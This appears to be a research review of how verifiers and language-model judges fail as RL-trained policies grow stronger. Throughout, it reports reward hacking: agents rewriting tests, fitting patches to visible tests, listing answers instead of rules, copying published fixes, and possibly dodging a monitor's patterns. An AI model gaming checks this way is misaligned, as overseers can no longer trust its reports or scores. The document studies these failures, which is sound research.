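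A strong generator fails on fewer problems than a weak one, and those problems may be unusual. To make the comparison fair, the team measured error detection only on problems that every generator had got wrong at least once, and gave the judges one wrong solution from each generator per problem. In mathematics, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Error detection declined similarly in all three subjects and with nearly every judge. The judges also accepted slightly more of the correct solutions from strong generators, and most judges already accepted over 70% of correct solutions.

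Accepting more wrong solutions from the stronger generator does more damage than the change in base rates. Suppose the Qwen judge accepts 95% of correct solutions from both generators. It accepts 32% of wrong solutions from the weaker one, so a correct solution earns on average 0.63 more reward than a wrong one. It accepts 83% of wrong solutions from the stronger one, which shrinks the difference to 0.12. If ties count as half, the judge ranks a correct solution above a wrong one 82% of the time for the weaker generator but only 56% for the stronger one, which is close to chance. Sampling more attempts would therefore recover only a weak signal.

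Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline to the kind of mistakes strong models make. A weak model often contradicts itself or gets simple arithmetic wrong, whereas a strong one might miss a case early on and then reason consistently from that omission to a false answer, leaving no obvious error for a judge to notice. To test this on a larger scale, the team had GPT-4.1-mini search 98,782 wrong solutions for three surface errors: self-contradictions, basic mistakes of arithmetic or fact, and missing final answers. These errors became rarer as the generators became stronger.

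That supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because GPT-4.1-mini is also a judge and may overlook subtle contradictions in a strong model's work. Faulty answer keys could also exaggerate the decline. When a strong model's answer differs from the key, it is more likely to be right than a weak model's would be, and a judge that accepts it would be recorded as missing an error. The team rechecked answers with other matching programs and with language models, which guards against misread answers but not mistakes in the key.

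Judges accepted fewer correct solutions as problems got harder, while their detection of errors showed no steady trend. Judges tend to work out their own answer for comparison, and on hard problems that answer is more often wrong. When GPT-4o reviewed the hard problems, 39.1% of its false rejections contained such a mistake. The usual remedy for saturation is to move an improving policy on to harder problems. A rule for checking sorted lists then works as well as before, but a judge without an answer key will probably reject more correct work.

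### Judges trained on older answers

Developers often train a judge for its task instead of just prompting a general model. The judge learns from the answers available at the time, but the models it later grades may write differently. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) simulated this change by dividing the models that produce answers into two groups. On a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, the older, weaker models answered 17% to 26% correctly, and the newer, stronger ones 42% to 50%.

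The judges compared pairs of answers to the same question, one correct and one incorrect. Both answers came from the same generator, so a judge could not learn to prefer one model's style. The judge saw each pair in both orders and received credit only if it chose the correct answer both times, so random guessing would score 25%. The team trained three models with 8 to 24 billion parameters as judges, using three training methods. To measure future-proofing, it trained a judge only on weaker models' answers, then subtracted the judge's accuracy on weaker models' answers from its accuracy on stronger models' answers. Both test sets used the same questions.

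All nine judges did worse on the stronger models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. The losses were smaller on multiple-choice knowledge questions, at most 1.8 points. No training method or judge size was consistently the most durable.

Outdated training data seems to be only part of the explanation, because stronger models' answers appear harder to judge in general, even for a judge that never specialised in weaker ones. Singh and colleagues report raw accuracies for the same three models before any training as judges, and these were also 2.7 to 4.7 points lower on the stronger generators' answers. The average drop was 3.5 points, compared with 3.6 for the trained judges.

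New judges trained from scratch on the stronger models' answers scored 0.3 to 7.6 points higher on such answers than the old judges did. Eight of the nine new judges were also more accurate on the stronger models' answers than on the weaker models'. A judge can therefore learn to handle the extra difficulty, at least across a capability gap of this size.

Updating old judges improved them less than full retraining did. The team took the three judges it had trained with direct preference optimisation, a method that teaches a model to favour better outputs over worse ones, and trained them further on data from the stronger generators. Their accuracy on strong answers rose by 3.3, 0.0 and 0.7 points, compared with 7.0, 4.3 and 4.4 points after full retraining. The team interprets the small gains as a sign that full retraining has little left to add, but the raw accuracies show the opposite,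 since the retrained judges were still about four points ahead. The updated judges had only one pass through the new data and the retrained ones had three, so a longer update might have raised accuracy more.

These losses look mild beside a fall in error detection from 68% to 17%. The two studies used different generators and also asked their judges different questions. Zhou and colleagues' judges had to decide whether a single solution was correct, so a persuasive mistake could fool them, while Singh and colleagues' judges saw a correct answer beside each mistake. Group-relative training needs only comparisons, which suggests that a judge comparing the policy's attempts may stay useful for longer as the policy improves than one that passes or fails each attempt separately. Neither study tests this directly, and even Singh and colleagues' best judge chose consistently and correctly on only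 71% of the strong generators' pairs.

### Grading whole repositories

Neither study involved coding agents. The Qwen team tested judges on a task closer to its own work, in which an agent builds an entire software repository from a written specification. It used NL2Repo, a benchmark of 104 such tasks. The judge, also an agent, broke the specification into a checklist, inspected and ran the code, and gave an overall score. The team compared these scores with the results of the original project's tests, which served as an approximate ground truth.

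For each task, the team kept up to four repositories written by various models and used Kendall's tau to measure how well a judge's ranking agreed with the test results. Each pair of repositories with different test results counts +1 if the judge ranks them in the same order as the tests, −1 if it reverses them and 0 if it scores them equally. Tau is the average of these values. It was 0.420 with DeepSeek V4 Pro as the judge, 0.493 with Qwen 3.6 Plus, 0.553 with Qwen 3.7 Plus and 0.579 with Claude Opus 4.7. If ties count as half correct, these judges ordered between 71% and 79% of pairs correctly.

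It took several revisions of the judge's instructions to get that far. Early versions of the judge read the code without running it, so plausible but broken repositories scored well. Some judges repaired the code before grading it, or excused failed tests by calling the program's different behaviour acceptable. With a Qwen model as judge, better instructions raised tau from 0.379 to 0.473. Even more detailed instructions left tau almost unchanged at 0.471, but the share of tasks in which the judge picked the best repository fell from 67.4% to 59.6%.

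A judge that ranks repositories well may still be poor at filtering out bad ones. Qwen 3.7 Plus ranked repositories much better than DeepSeek V4 Pro did, but the repositories DeepSeek scored 8 or higher had slightly better test results on average than those Qwen scored 8 or higher (0.611 against 0.595). Reinforcement learning needs good ranking across the whole range of quality, while selecting examples to imitate mainly requires keeping bad ones out.

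The team then used a judge to select training examples. One of its own advanced models wrote the repositories and graded them, and the team trained the smaller Qwen 3.6 Turbo on those that scored at least 8. This raised the smaller model's benchmark score from 11.41 to 23.52. Training on a random sample of the same size raised it to 21.61, and training on all 19,050 examples that had passed simple automatic checks, about twice as many, raised it to 24.75.

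With the amount of data fixed, selecting examples with the judge improved the score, but doubling the data without a judge improved it more, though it required more training. Even the judge's 1.91-point advantage over random selection is uncertain. The model trained on the full set scored 23.14, 21.15 and then 24.75 at successive checkpoints, so two-point differences can arise from when training stops. The experiment also used the judge just once, to choose examples from a generator that did not change in response.

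The team chose the repositories in its ranking test for their varied test scores, which makes them easier to tell apart than several good attempts by one strong policy. The test therefore doesn't show what happens to a judge as the policy it scores improves, and the team's warning about judges tuned on weak generators remains an untested expectation.

### Whether better judges close the gap

But judges can improve too. The newer Qwen model ranked repositories better than its predecessor, and Zhou and colleagues found that models which solve more problems are generally better judges. The correlation between solving and judging ability exceeded 0.9 on problems of medium difficulty. A developer might therefore keep up by replacing the judge with each new generation of models, without specially training it.

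Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as judges. As the generators became stronger, both judges detected fewer errors and the gap between them narrowed, so the advantage of the larger judge shrank just when a strong policy would need it. On hard mathematics problems, the average of a judge's accuracy on correct and on wrong solutions levelled off at around 0.65, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Two judges that reason at length before giving a verdict also detected fewer errors from stronger generators.

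The team also measured how much a judge raises the share of correct solutions by discarding those it rejects. With strong generators, neither judge raised it by more than about 10 percentage points, partly because a generator that is already right 90% of the time leaves only 10 points to gain. The fall in error detection is better evidence, but it was measured with judges no stronger than the models of 2024 and early 2025. A judge far ahead of the generator might still catch most of its mistakes. In training, though, the policy is often among the best models a developer has, so a judge far ahead of it may not exist.

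How much a stronger judge helps also depends on which mistakes it makes. Suppose a judge solves each problem itself and accepts a solution only if the answers match. Suppose also that the judge and the generator are each right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, the judge rejects at least 90% of the generator's wrong answers. If they make the same errors on the same problems, the judge rejects none of them, even though it is still right 90% of the time. It also never rejects a correct answer, so people could mistake its complete agreement with the generator for reliability.

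Models show signs of sharing errors in this way. Singh and colleagues excluded each judge's own base model from the generators because earlier research had found that models struggle to judge their own answers and tend to favour them. Zhou and colleagues cite concurrent work by Lu and colleagues in which judging worked particularly well across model families. In Zhou and colleagues' most striking example, a Qwen judge misses errors by a Qwen generator that it might have caught in a Llama model, so some of that drop may be due to the models' shared family rather than the generator's strength. Shared family is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because nearly all judges showed the decline.

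Using judges from different model families should help, but their agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. In the SWE-Gym audit, Claude and GPT models largely agreed on which tasks had faulty tests, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.80. When two people examined 15 passing patches that the audit had classed as wrong, one judged 10 to be wrong and the other 12. The sample is tiny, and the people may have been mistaken, but models can evidently agree with each other more than people agree with them.

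In the Qwen team's data-filtering experiment, the same model wrote and graded the repositories, a setup in which shared errors should be most common. If filtering's small advantage over random selection is real, the judge still caught some errors. It could run the code, and a program that crashes on 31 March will crash even if the generator and the judge overlooked the same problem. But the judge has to choose that date, and it probably won't if both it and the generator overlook the ends of months.

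## How accepted errors grow under training, and whether capability makes it worse

Training reinforces accepted errors along with correct attempts, and either can come to dominate. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) models this competition under a fixed verifier.

Each attempt is correct, an accepted error or rejected, assuming that the verifier never rejects a correct attempt. This assumption isolates the effect of accepted errors. The policy's acceptance rate p is the share of all attempts that pass, and its error share q is the share of passing attempts that are wrong. Correct attempts make up p(1 − q) of the total, and accepted errors make up pq.

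Suppose training raises p, the share of attempts accepted, from 0.6 to 0.8, while q, the share of accepted attempts that are wrong, rises from 0.1 to 0.4. Correct attempts fall from 54% of the total (0.6 × 0.9) to 48% (0.8 × 0.6), and accepted errors rise from 6% to 32%. The average reward equals p, so the training log would show only the improvement from 0.6 to 0.8. A growing error share doesn't always mean the policy is getting worse, though. If q had risen to just 0.2, correct attempts would have grown to 64%.

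Moya and colleagues treat training as gradient flow, in which the model's parameters move continuously in the direction that raises p fastest. Under gradient flow p never falls, but correctness can. It is falling at a given moment exactly when

p × (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of change of p)

The right side is the correctness gained because more attempts pass, and the left side is the correctness lost because more of the passing attempts are wrong. In the example, p averages 0.7 and q averages 0.25, so the gain is 0.75 × 0.2, or 15 percentage points, and the loss is 0.7 × 0.3, or 21 points, which leaves correctness 6 points lower. The paper's Proposition 3.1 states that reward rises while correctness falls during some stretch of a run if and only if this inequality holds at some moment, though correctness may recover later.

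### Why errors can outgrow correct attempts

Training can change the ratio of correct attempts to accepted errors even though both earn the same reward, because each update changes parameters that affect both kinds of attempt, usually to different degrees.

Let c, e and r be the gradients of the log-probability of correct attempts, accepted errors and rejected attempts. Each is the direction in which changing the parameters makes that group more likely fastest, and its length is the steepness of the rise. Proposition 3.2 states that, as long as all three groups occur, the error share grows exactly when

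(e − c) · (c − r) + q × |e − c|² > 0

The dot product in the first term is positive when the two differences point in broadly the same direction and negative when they point in broadly opposite directions.

Moya and colleagues call the second term hack bias. It is never negative, and it grows with q because accepted errors contribute more to the update when they are more common. In their simplest example, the policy chooses among one correct answer, one accepted error and one rejected answer, with a separate adjustable number for each. The formula then reduces to 2q − 1, so the error's share of accepted attempts grows if it is already more than half and shrinks if it is less.

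The first term, correctness-to-hack leakage, can be positive or negative. It is positive when a change that favours correct attempts over rejected ones also favours errors over correct attempts. For example, a policy for the date library might have a single adjustable number, which sets how strongly it favours patches that mention 31 January. Failing patches never mention that date, correct patches mention it once, and patches with a special case mention it twice. The difference in mentions is 1 at each step, so the formula gives 1 + q, and the special case becomes more common however rare it is at the start.

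Now suppose the number instead sets how strongly the policy favours patches that handle many months. Failing patches handle none, the special case handles one, and correct patches handle all twelve. The formula gives −132 + 121q, which is negative for every possible q, so the special case loses ground. The same faulty tests can therefore lead to opposite results, depending on what the policy learns from them.

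A rising error share strengthens hack bias, which can create a feedback loop. But the gradients also change as the model learns, so an error share that is growing may not keep growing. Moya and colleagues simulated this with a small neural network that started with two-thirds of its attempts accepted. When half of the accepted attempts were errors, correctness fell from the start. When 30% were errors, it rose and then fell. When 10% were errors, reward and correctness both rose throughout the simulation.

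They then trained Qwen2-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits, following rules in the prompt, but the verifier checked only the last pair. Each prompt also contained a hint that ended in the right pair but had at least one mistake before it. Copying the hint therefore always passed the check but gave a wrong answer. Before reinforcement learning, the team fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and rejected answers.

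After 20 rounds of training with group-relative advantages, average acceptance on test prompts rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while correctness fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five runs showed the same pattern, and so did training from a different fine-tuning mixture. Accepted errors can therefore displace correct answers in ordinary training, which uses sampled attempts and finite steps. But the team had taught the model to copy hints, and errors made up 56% of its accepted attempts at the start, so the experiment doesn't show how often a model would find such a shortcut unaided.

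### Longer training or a larger model

Training makes a policy more capable, but it also gives the policy more rewards from the same faulty verifier. Either change could increase accepted errors. Developers can also raise capability by starting with a larger model or letting the model reason longer before it answers. A larger model might find loopholes that a smaller one misses, but it might also solve more tasks correctly and so start with a lower error share.

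Early evidence that capability makes hacking worse came from Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained agents in four simulated environments: road traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine proxy rewards for these environments, each differing from the true reward in a known way. Their main measure of capability was the size of the agent's neural network, which they varied by a factor of between 100 and 10,000. As capability increased, the true reward fell under five of the nine proxies. Under four of those five, the agent's behaviour changed abruptly at some network size and the true reward dropped sharply. They call this a phase transition.

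In one traffic task, the true goal was a short average commute, and the proxy was a high average speed. Smaller networks let cars merge from a ramp, which slowed the highway slightly. Larger ones stopped the cars on the ramp, so the many cars already on the highway drove faster, but the average commute became much longer.

Pan and colleagues also varied capability in other ways. Finer control over a car's acceleration lowered the true reward while the proxy reward stayed about the same. More infection testing, which gave the pandemic agent better information, lowered the true reward slightly. In Riverraid, longer training on a proxy that penalised jerky movement too little first raised the true reward and then lowered it. Even so, their overview lists that proxy among the four that caused no drop, apparently because larger networks didn't cause the same decline. Under another Riverraid proxy,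 agents with larger networks flew better and earned more true reward.

These agents learned their tasks from the proxy, so a larger network was mostly a better optimiser of it. Some of the failures also depend on which reward the team called true. In the insulin task, larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin, which counts as a failure only because the team chose cost as the true reward.

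Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compared longer optimisation with larger policies in language models. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the source of the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on its judgments and used these as proxies. During reinforcement learning, the true reward rose and then fell along the curve

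R(d) = d × (α − β × log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, α sets the initial gain, and β sets how strongly further optimisation reduces that gain. The curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level when d is about 2.7 times as large. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the policy could move further before the true reward peaked. Adding a KL penalty to the reward had the same effect on the true reward as stopping earlier.

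The curve describes what happens as one policy keeps training. The team also compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from training, but it did not overoptimise more. The KL divergence at which true reward peaked and the gap between proxy and true reward were almost the same for both policies. A second comparison with a much larger reward model gave similar results.

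That result contradicts a simple rule that larger models exploit a proxy more, but it comes from only two model sizes. Gao and colleagues also warn that their formulas may stop holding once models are capable enough to manipulate the proxy actively, which they thought their own models could not do. Their results may differ from Pan and colleagues' partly because their policies had already learned from text and human demonstrations, so the larger one could begin with better answers instead of learning everything from the proxy.

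### Lists that pass for rules

More recent models can find shortcuts that are easy to define exactly. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave models descriptions of trains labelled eastbound or westbound and asked for a general rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". A verifier that checks only the labels also accepts an answer that lists the eastbound trains by name. To catch this, the team renamed the trains and their cars and retested the same answer, which still works if it is a real rule but fails if it is a list of names. Some shortcuts were harder to spot by eye because they were written as rules but listed particular cars.

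The table adds up results over 1,000 tasks of increasing difficulty. The last column is the error share q, calculated from the other two.

| Model | Tasks solved with a real rule | Shortcuts | Error share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82% | 4 | 0.5% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 80% | 83 | 9% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 68% | 32 | 5% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 55% | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5 nano | 47% | 368 | 44% |
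| OLMo-3 32B | 45% | 0 | 0% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 39% | 13 | 3% |

Within the GPT-5 family, the largest model used almost no shortcuts and the smallest used hundreds. But OpenAI hasn't published its training methods, so these models may differ in more than size. Small size alone doesn't produce shortcuts, since OLMo-3 7B, an open model, used none, though it solved fewer than one task in eight.

The comparison within GPT-5 mini is cleaner because presumably only the amount of reasoning changed. With more reasoning, the model found more real rules and more shortcuts. Correctness rose along with acceptance and the error share, which Moya and colleagues' inequality allows.

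The main difference between OLMo-3 and OLMo-3.1 is that OLMo-3.1 had more reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. OLMo-3.1 used 13 shortcuts, while OLMo-3 used none. It also solved fewer tasks, but 13 shortcuts are too few to explain that drop. Models without this kind of training, including GPT-4o and the Ministral family, used no shortcuts, although Helff and colleagues had to assume how developers trained the closed models.

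To test whether the verifier causes the shortcuts, the team trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, one against the check that accepts lists and the other against the check with renamed trains. For the first copy, scores on the two checks rose together until about step 250, then separated, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. The score for real rules levelled off but didn't collapse. For the second copy, the gap stayed near zero.

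The two runs differed only in the verifier, so they are good evidence that longer training against a faulty verifier can produce accepted errors, though they cover only one kind of task and one model size. There is similar evidence from a larger model. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which developed its reasoning through reinforcement learning, hacked substantially more often than its sibling model DeepSeek-V3 on identical tasks. But reinforcement learning also made R1-Zero better at reasoning, so the comparison can't separate the effect of training on rewards from the effect of greater ability.

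More reasoning may also speed up reward hacking without changing its final level. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) trained models on a fake reward and counted how many answers contained the word "absolutely". Models that reasoned before answering exploited the reward sooner than models that didn't, but both ended close to the maximum.

### Hacks inherited from earlier training

The error share at the start of reinforcement learning depends partly on what the model learned before. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a puzzle in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model can edit both its solution file and the file containing the test, so it can solve the puzzle, change the target to something easier, or rewrite the test so that it always passes. A separate program checks the answer against the original puzzle, but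 this check does not affect the training reward.

The team first trained eight models with reinforcement learning alone. Only two learned to hack, one with 3 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. Several other models of 7 or 8 billion parameters got better at the puzzle itself.

In a second experiment, the team fine-tuned the models on 15,599 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, all of which had passed the test, before starting reinforcement learning. About 1.2% of these solutions were hacks, because o4-mini had sometimes cheated when it could not find an answer. All the models still hacked at a rate near zero after fine-tuning, but reinforcement learning then raised the hacking rates of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B above 96% in the final evaluation. When the team removed the hacks from the examples and repeated the process with Qwen2.5-7B, hacking stayed near zero and the model solved about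 78% of the puzzles.

The verifier and the reinforcement learning were the same in both cases, so a few examples from earlier training caused the difference. Moya and colleagues' simulations also showed that the starting share of errors matters. But hacking here grew from almost nothing, which couldn't happen in their three-answer example, where errors grow only if they are in the majority.

The low hacking rates of small models in Khalifa and colleagues' experiments don't show that larger models are more susceptible. After fine-tuning on the same examples, Llama3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B had hacking rates below 20%, but the larger Llama3.1-8B barely hacked at all. The low rates were also not fixed by model size. When the team fine-tuned smaller models on sets of 2,000 examples with a higher proportion of hacks, Llama3.2-3B reached a hacking rate of about 80% even when only 5% of the examples were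 hacks. Those 100 hacks were fewer than the roughly 187 in the original set, so the proportion of hacks seems to have mattered more than their number.

Hacking learned on the puzzle also carried over to HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming tasks. Among Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that a monitoring model classed as hacks rose from 4% before this training to 41% afterwards. The hacks took a different form on HumanEval, where the model wrote the expected outputs of visible tests directly into its code. A policy can therefore carry a tendency to hack from one task to another, even if the new task's verifier played no part in training.

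### Hard tasks and strong models

Several other recent comparisons find less hacking in more capable models. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models to answer safety questions about images. Hacking rates fell as models grew and as the reward improved, but the lowest rate, from a 32-billion-parameter model trained with the better reward, was still 11.9%. *SpecBench* (2026) compared coding agents' results on public and hidden tests. Nearly all the agents did very well on the public tests, but the weaker ones did much worse on the hidden tests, and even the strongest scored lower on them.

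The SpecBench gap may overstate hacking by weak models. Khalifa and colleagues point out that code can pass visible tests and fail hidden ones because of ordinary mistakes. SpecBench also measured capability with a general knowledge test and compared existing models, so it found a correlation but did not isolate the effect of capability.

Task difficulty complicates these comparisons. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five recent models on text games and found that most hacked more as the games got harder. Helff and colleagues counted 40 shortcuts on the easier half of their tasks and 458 on the harder half. GPT-5 nano took most of these shortcuts, but GPT-5 mini at high effort showed a similar pattern, with 70% of its shortcuts on the hardest quarter of the tasks.

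Task difficulty may matter in training partly because the group-relative advantage compares each attempt with the others in its group. A hack gets no reinforcement if all the honest attempts in its group also pass, and the most if it is the only attempt that passes, so hacks are reinforced most on tasks the policy can't yet solve. A more capable model has fewer such tasks in a fixed set, but training it on harder tasks brings them back.

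The evidence is strongest on training. Helff and colleagues' paired runs show that continued training against a faulty verifier can make accepted errors more common, and Gao and colleagues show that it can eventually lower the true reward, though neither outcome is inevitable. The evidence on capability itself is mixed. Larger networks did more damage under several of Pan and colleagues' proxies, while larger language models often hacked less. More reasoning led GPT-5 mini to take more shortcuts but also to find more real solutions. None of these studies fully isolates capability, which would require comparing models with the same starting error share and the same amount of training, on tasks equally hard for each.

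A stronger model may hack less often and still find a loophole that weaker models never reach, as the frontier model did when it copied published fixes from GitHub. A low hacking rate among today's models therefore doesn't show that the next model will be unable to exploit the verifier.

The distinction between training and capability matters to the Qwen team's claim because it affects when a verifier needs repair. If accepted errors come mainly from long training against one verifier, a developer could reuse that verifier with a new, stronger model, at least for a while. If they come from capability itself, the verifier could fail as soon as the stronger model starts training.

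## What happened when coding agents were trained on tests and judges

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team trained agents using tests for software repair and language-model judges for web pages. The repair tasks came from GitHub pull requests and, like the date-library example, had pass-or-fail tests.

Before training, the team closed the leaks it knew about. It deleted each project's history after the pull request, since later versions contain the fix, and cut off network access for tasks that didn't need it. An automated reviewer then checked full records (trajectories) of attempts at the training tasks by an internal model, Qwen-Turbo. It looked for seven kinds of behaviour that might let a patch pass the tests without real debugging.

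| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting the patch to visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% |
| Searching the project's history for the fix | 21.11% | 56.55% |
| Writing the patch with the grader in mind | 8.78% | 56.39% |
| Altering how the tests run | 8.25% | 41.47% |
| Altering the tests or their expected results | 3.69% | 47.29% |
| Looking up information about the fix elsewhere | 7.03% | 61.69% |
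| Retrieving an existing solution | 4.32% | 72.34% |
| All attempts | 100% | 59.99% |

Attempts that retrieved an existing solution were rare, but their pass rate was 12.35 percentage points above average, and they accounted for about one in twenty passes. The first five behaviours were associated with below-average pass rates. The team takes this as a sign that its precautions had made the known leaks less useful for passing.

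These are only associations. An agent may start altering tests because it is stuck, in which case its pass rate would be low even if the tampering helped. Published solutions may be easiest to find for well-documented projects, whose bugs may be easier to fix anyway. The team would have had to block a shortcut and rerun the same tasks to measure how much it helped.

### Training with a monitor

The team then compared training Qwen-Turbo on the tests alone with training it on the tests plus a monitor. The monitor checked each attempt's commands, network requests, file edits and final patch against a list of suspicious patterns, which the team extended during training. When an attempt matched a pattern, the trainer penalized individual tokens, the words and word fragments that make up the attempt.

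The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a simpler rule, in which a judge examines patches that pass the tests, and any that it classes as hacks get zero reward. Suppose that, of eight patches for the date library, two pass with the agent's own fixes, two pass because the agent pasted in a published fix, and four fail. With the tests alone, all four passing patches get an advantage of +1. With the extra rule, the agent's own fixes get +1.73 and the pasted ones get −0.58, so the update makes pasting less likely.

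The Qwen team evaluated both models on three versions of SWE-bench. It counted a pass as clean if the monitor flagged nothing suspicious in the attempt. Each cell gives the result without the monitor and then with it, and the last column is the sum of clean and flagged passes.

| Benchmark | Clean passes | Flagged passes | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.49% → 64.98% | 41.35% → 0.70% | 77.84% → 65.68% |
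| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.73% → 66.33% | 23.76% → 0.84% | 74.49% → 67.17% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 33.43% → 50.27% | 20.61% → 0.13% | 54.04% → 50.40% |
| Average | 40.22% → 60.53% | 28.57% → 0.56% | 68.79% → 61.09% |

The unmonitored model's raw pass rate was 7.7 points higher than the monitored model's, so anyone choosing by that measure would have picked it. But about 42% of its passes involved flagged behaviour, compared with 1% of the monitored model's. In the unmonitored run, the pass rate could keep rising while a growing share of passes relied on shortcuts. Clean passes fell sharply late in that run, but not in the monitored one.

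Better tests would not have solved most of this problem if the flagged passes came mainly from copied fixes. *One to More, More to One* (2026), another paper on training coding agents, distinguishes between tricking the verifier into passing a wrong patch and retrieving the published fix, which may be correct. When the retrieved fix is correct, passing it is the right result, but the tests can't detect that the agent did no debugging. Training then reinforces looking up the answer, which doesn't help with a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

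### How much of the gain was skill

Clean passes rose from 40.22% to 60.53% because the agent used flagged behaviour less often, not because its ability grew by that much. The share of attempts without flagged behaviour rose from 62% to 99%, while the pass rate among those attempts fell slightly, from about 65% to 61%. This fall isn't evidence that the agent lost skill, because the unmonitored agent may have avoided shortcuts mainly on easier tasks.

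The clean score also counts every flagged pass as a failure, even if the agent could have solved the task without the shortcut. Finding out how often it could requires blocking the shortcuts and retesting the same model.

Jain, at the coding-tool company Cursor, did this with other models in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. An auditing agent read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro and concluded that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved the fix. Jain then removed the project histories and restricted internet access, and the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Retrieved fixes had accounted for about 55 percentage points of the original score, but blocking them lowered it by only 14, so the model could apparently solve roughly three-quarters of those tasks by itself. In the revision of SWE-bench Pro described earlier, 237 of 351 copied solutions, or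 68%, still passed after the engineers blocked GitHub.

If the unmonitored Qwen model could also have solved 68% to 74% of its flagged tasks honestly, its score without shortcuts would have been about 60% or 61%, almost the same as the monitored model's. This is a rough estimate, because the 68% to 74% range comes from stronger models and Qwen-Turbo may depend more on its shortcuts. But it is quite possible that the monitor mostly changed the agent's habits and added little to its skill.

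The team also used the same monitor to shape training and to decide which passes were clean. A policy can avoid penalties by giving up shortcuts or by finding ones that the monitor doesn't recognise, and the flagged rate falls either way. The drop in total passes suggests that the agent gave up something useful, because switching to equally effective hidden shortcuts would have kept the total from falling. It may still have switched in some cases.

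The monitor may also flag honest work. In one of the team's examples of test tampering, an agent adds a new test file, perhaps only to reproduce the bug. A second monitor not used in training, or people reading a random sample of passes, would have measured both problems better.

### Judges that look at a page and judges that use it

Tests can't easily determine whether a web page looks good or an animation runs smoothly, so the Qwen team used judges for frontend work, which covers the parts of a website that people see and use. Its static judge splits each request into about 26 checks on things like function, content and layout, and scores them using screenshots and source code.

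The team compared this judge with human graders on 671 tasks and eight models. It ranked the models much as people did, with rank correlations equivalent to ordering 24 or 25 of the 28 pairs of models as people did. On individual comparisons, however, it agreed with people only 34% to 41% of the time. The paper doesn't explain how it counted ties, so these percentages may not be worse than chance. The gap still matters for training, because ranking whole models averages out many individual mistakes, whereas a reward has to distinguish between separate attempts at the same page.

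The team also built an interactive judge. A planning model writes a list of actions, such as clicking a button or filling in a form, and a program carries them out in a real browser. A judge model then uses a checklist to score images from a recording of the session, together with the source code.

The team trained models with reinforcement learning against two static judges and the interactive one. Models trained against the static judges learned to write longer and longer styling and scripting code because this raised their scores. With the interactive judge, code length stayed stable and test scores were higher.

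The team says this is because the interactive judge rewards how the page behaves, not its source code. But that judge also reads the code, so a policy might still learn to influence it through the code. The team presents the comparison only as training curves and doesn't state which grader produced the test scores, so the size of the advantage is hard to assess.

People's ratings provide some support for the interactive judge. The team used the judge to select training examples from groups of four attempts. After training on those examples, an intermediate Qwen model rose from 78 to 84 on a benchmark graded by people and from 1,509 to 1,545 on an automatic benchmark, where repeated evaluations of one model varied by up to 30 points. The gains show that the selected data helped, but not that interaction was the reason, because the team didn't repeat the training with examples chosen by a static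 judge.

As far as the paper describes, all three judges stayed the same during their training runs. The experiment therefore shows that one fixed judge, the interactive one, kept working longer than the other two. It offers no evidence that this judge later failed or needed updating.

### Two missing comparisons

The unmonitored repair run is good evidence that a fixed reward can become less reliable as training continues. The tests stayed the same, but passing them became a worse indicator of honest work. The run can't show that every fixed reward will fail, and the paper lacks two experiments that would have tested that wider claim more directly.

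One missing experiment is a run with a frozen monitor, which appears in neither the main text nor the appendices. The team compared a run without a monitor to one with a monitor it kept updating, so the benefit could have come entirely from the original list of patterns. A third run that kept the original list unchanged would have separated the effect of monitoring from the effect of updating. If that run's clean passes had held up under an independent check, updating would have been unnecessary, at least for a run of that length. If they had dropped sharply late in training, the case for co-evolution would be much stronger.

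The other missing experiment would use one unchanged verifier to score attempts by steadily stronger policies, then compare those scores with a more reliable standard. In the closest test in the appendices, the interactive judge repeatedly scored pages made by Claude Opus 4.7 and an intermediate Qwen model. That test measured how much the scores varied between repetitions, not whether they were right. The ranking test for the repository evaluator, described earlier, used a fixed collection of finished projects.

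### The same tests on newer models

Jain's comparison at Cursor comes closer to the second missing experiment, although it concerns evaluation, not training. He ran several models on SWE-bench Multilingual under ordinary conditions and again with the project histories removed and the internet restricted. The results below use each model's highest listed setting for reasoning effort (Composer has only one).

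| Model | Ordinary conditions | Restricted conditions | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.80% | 80.47% | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
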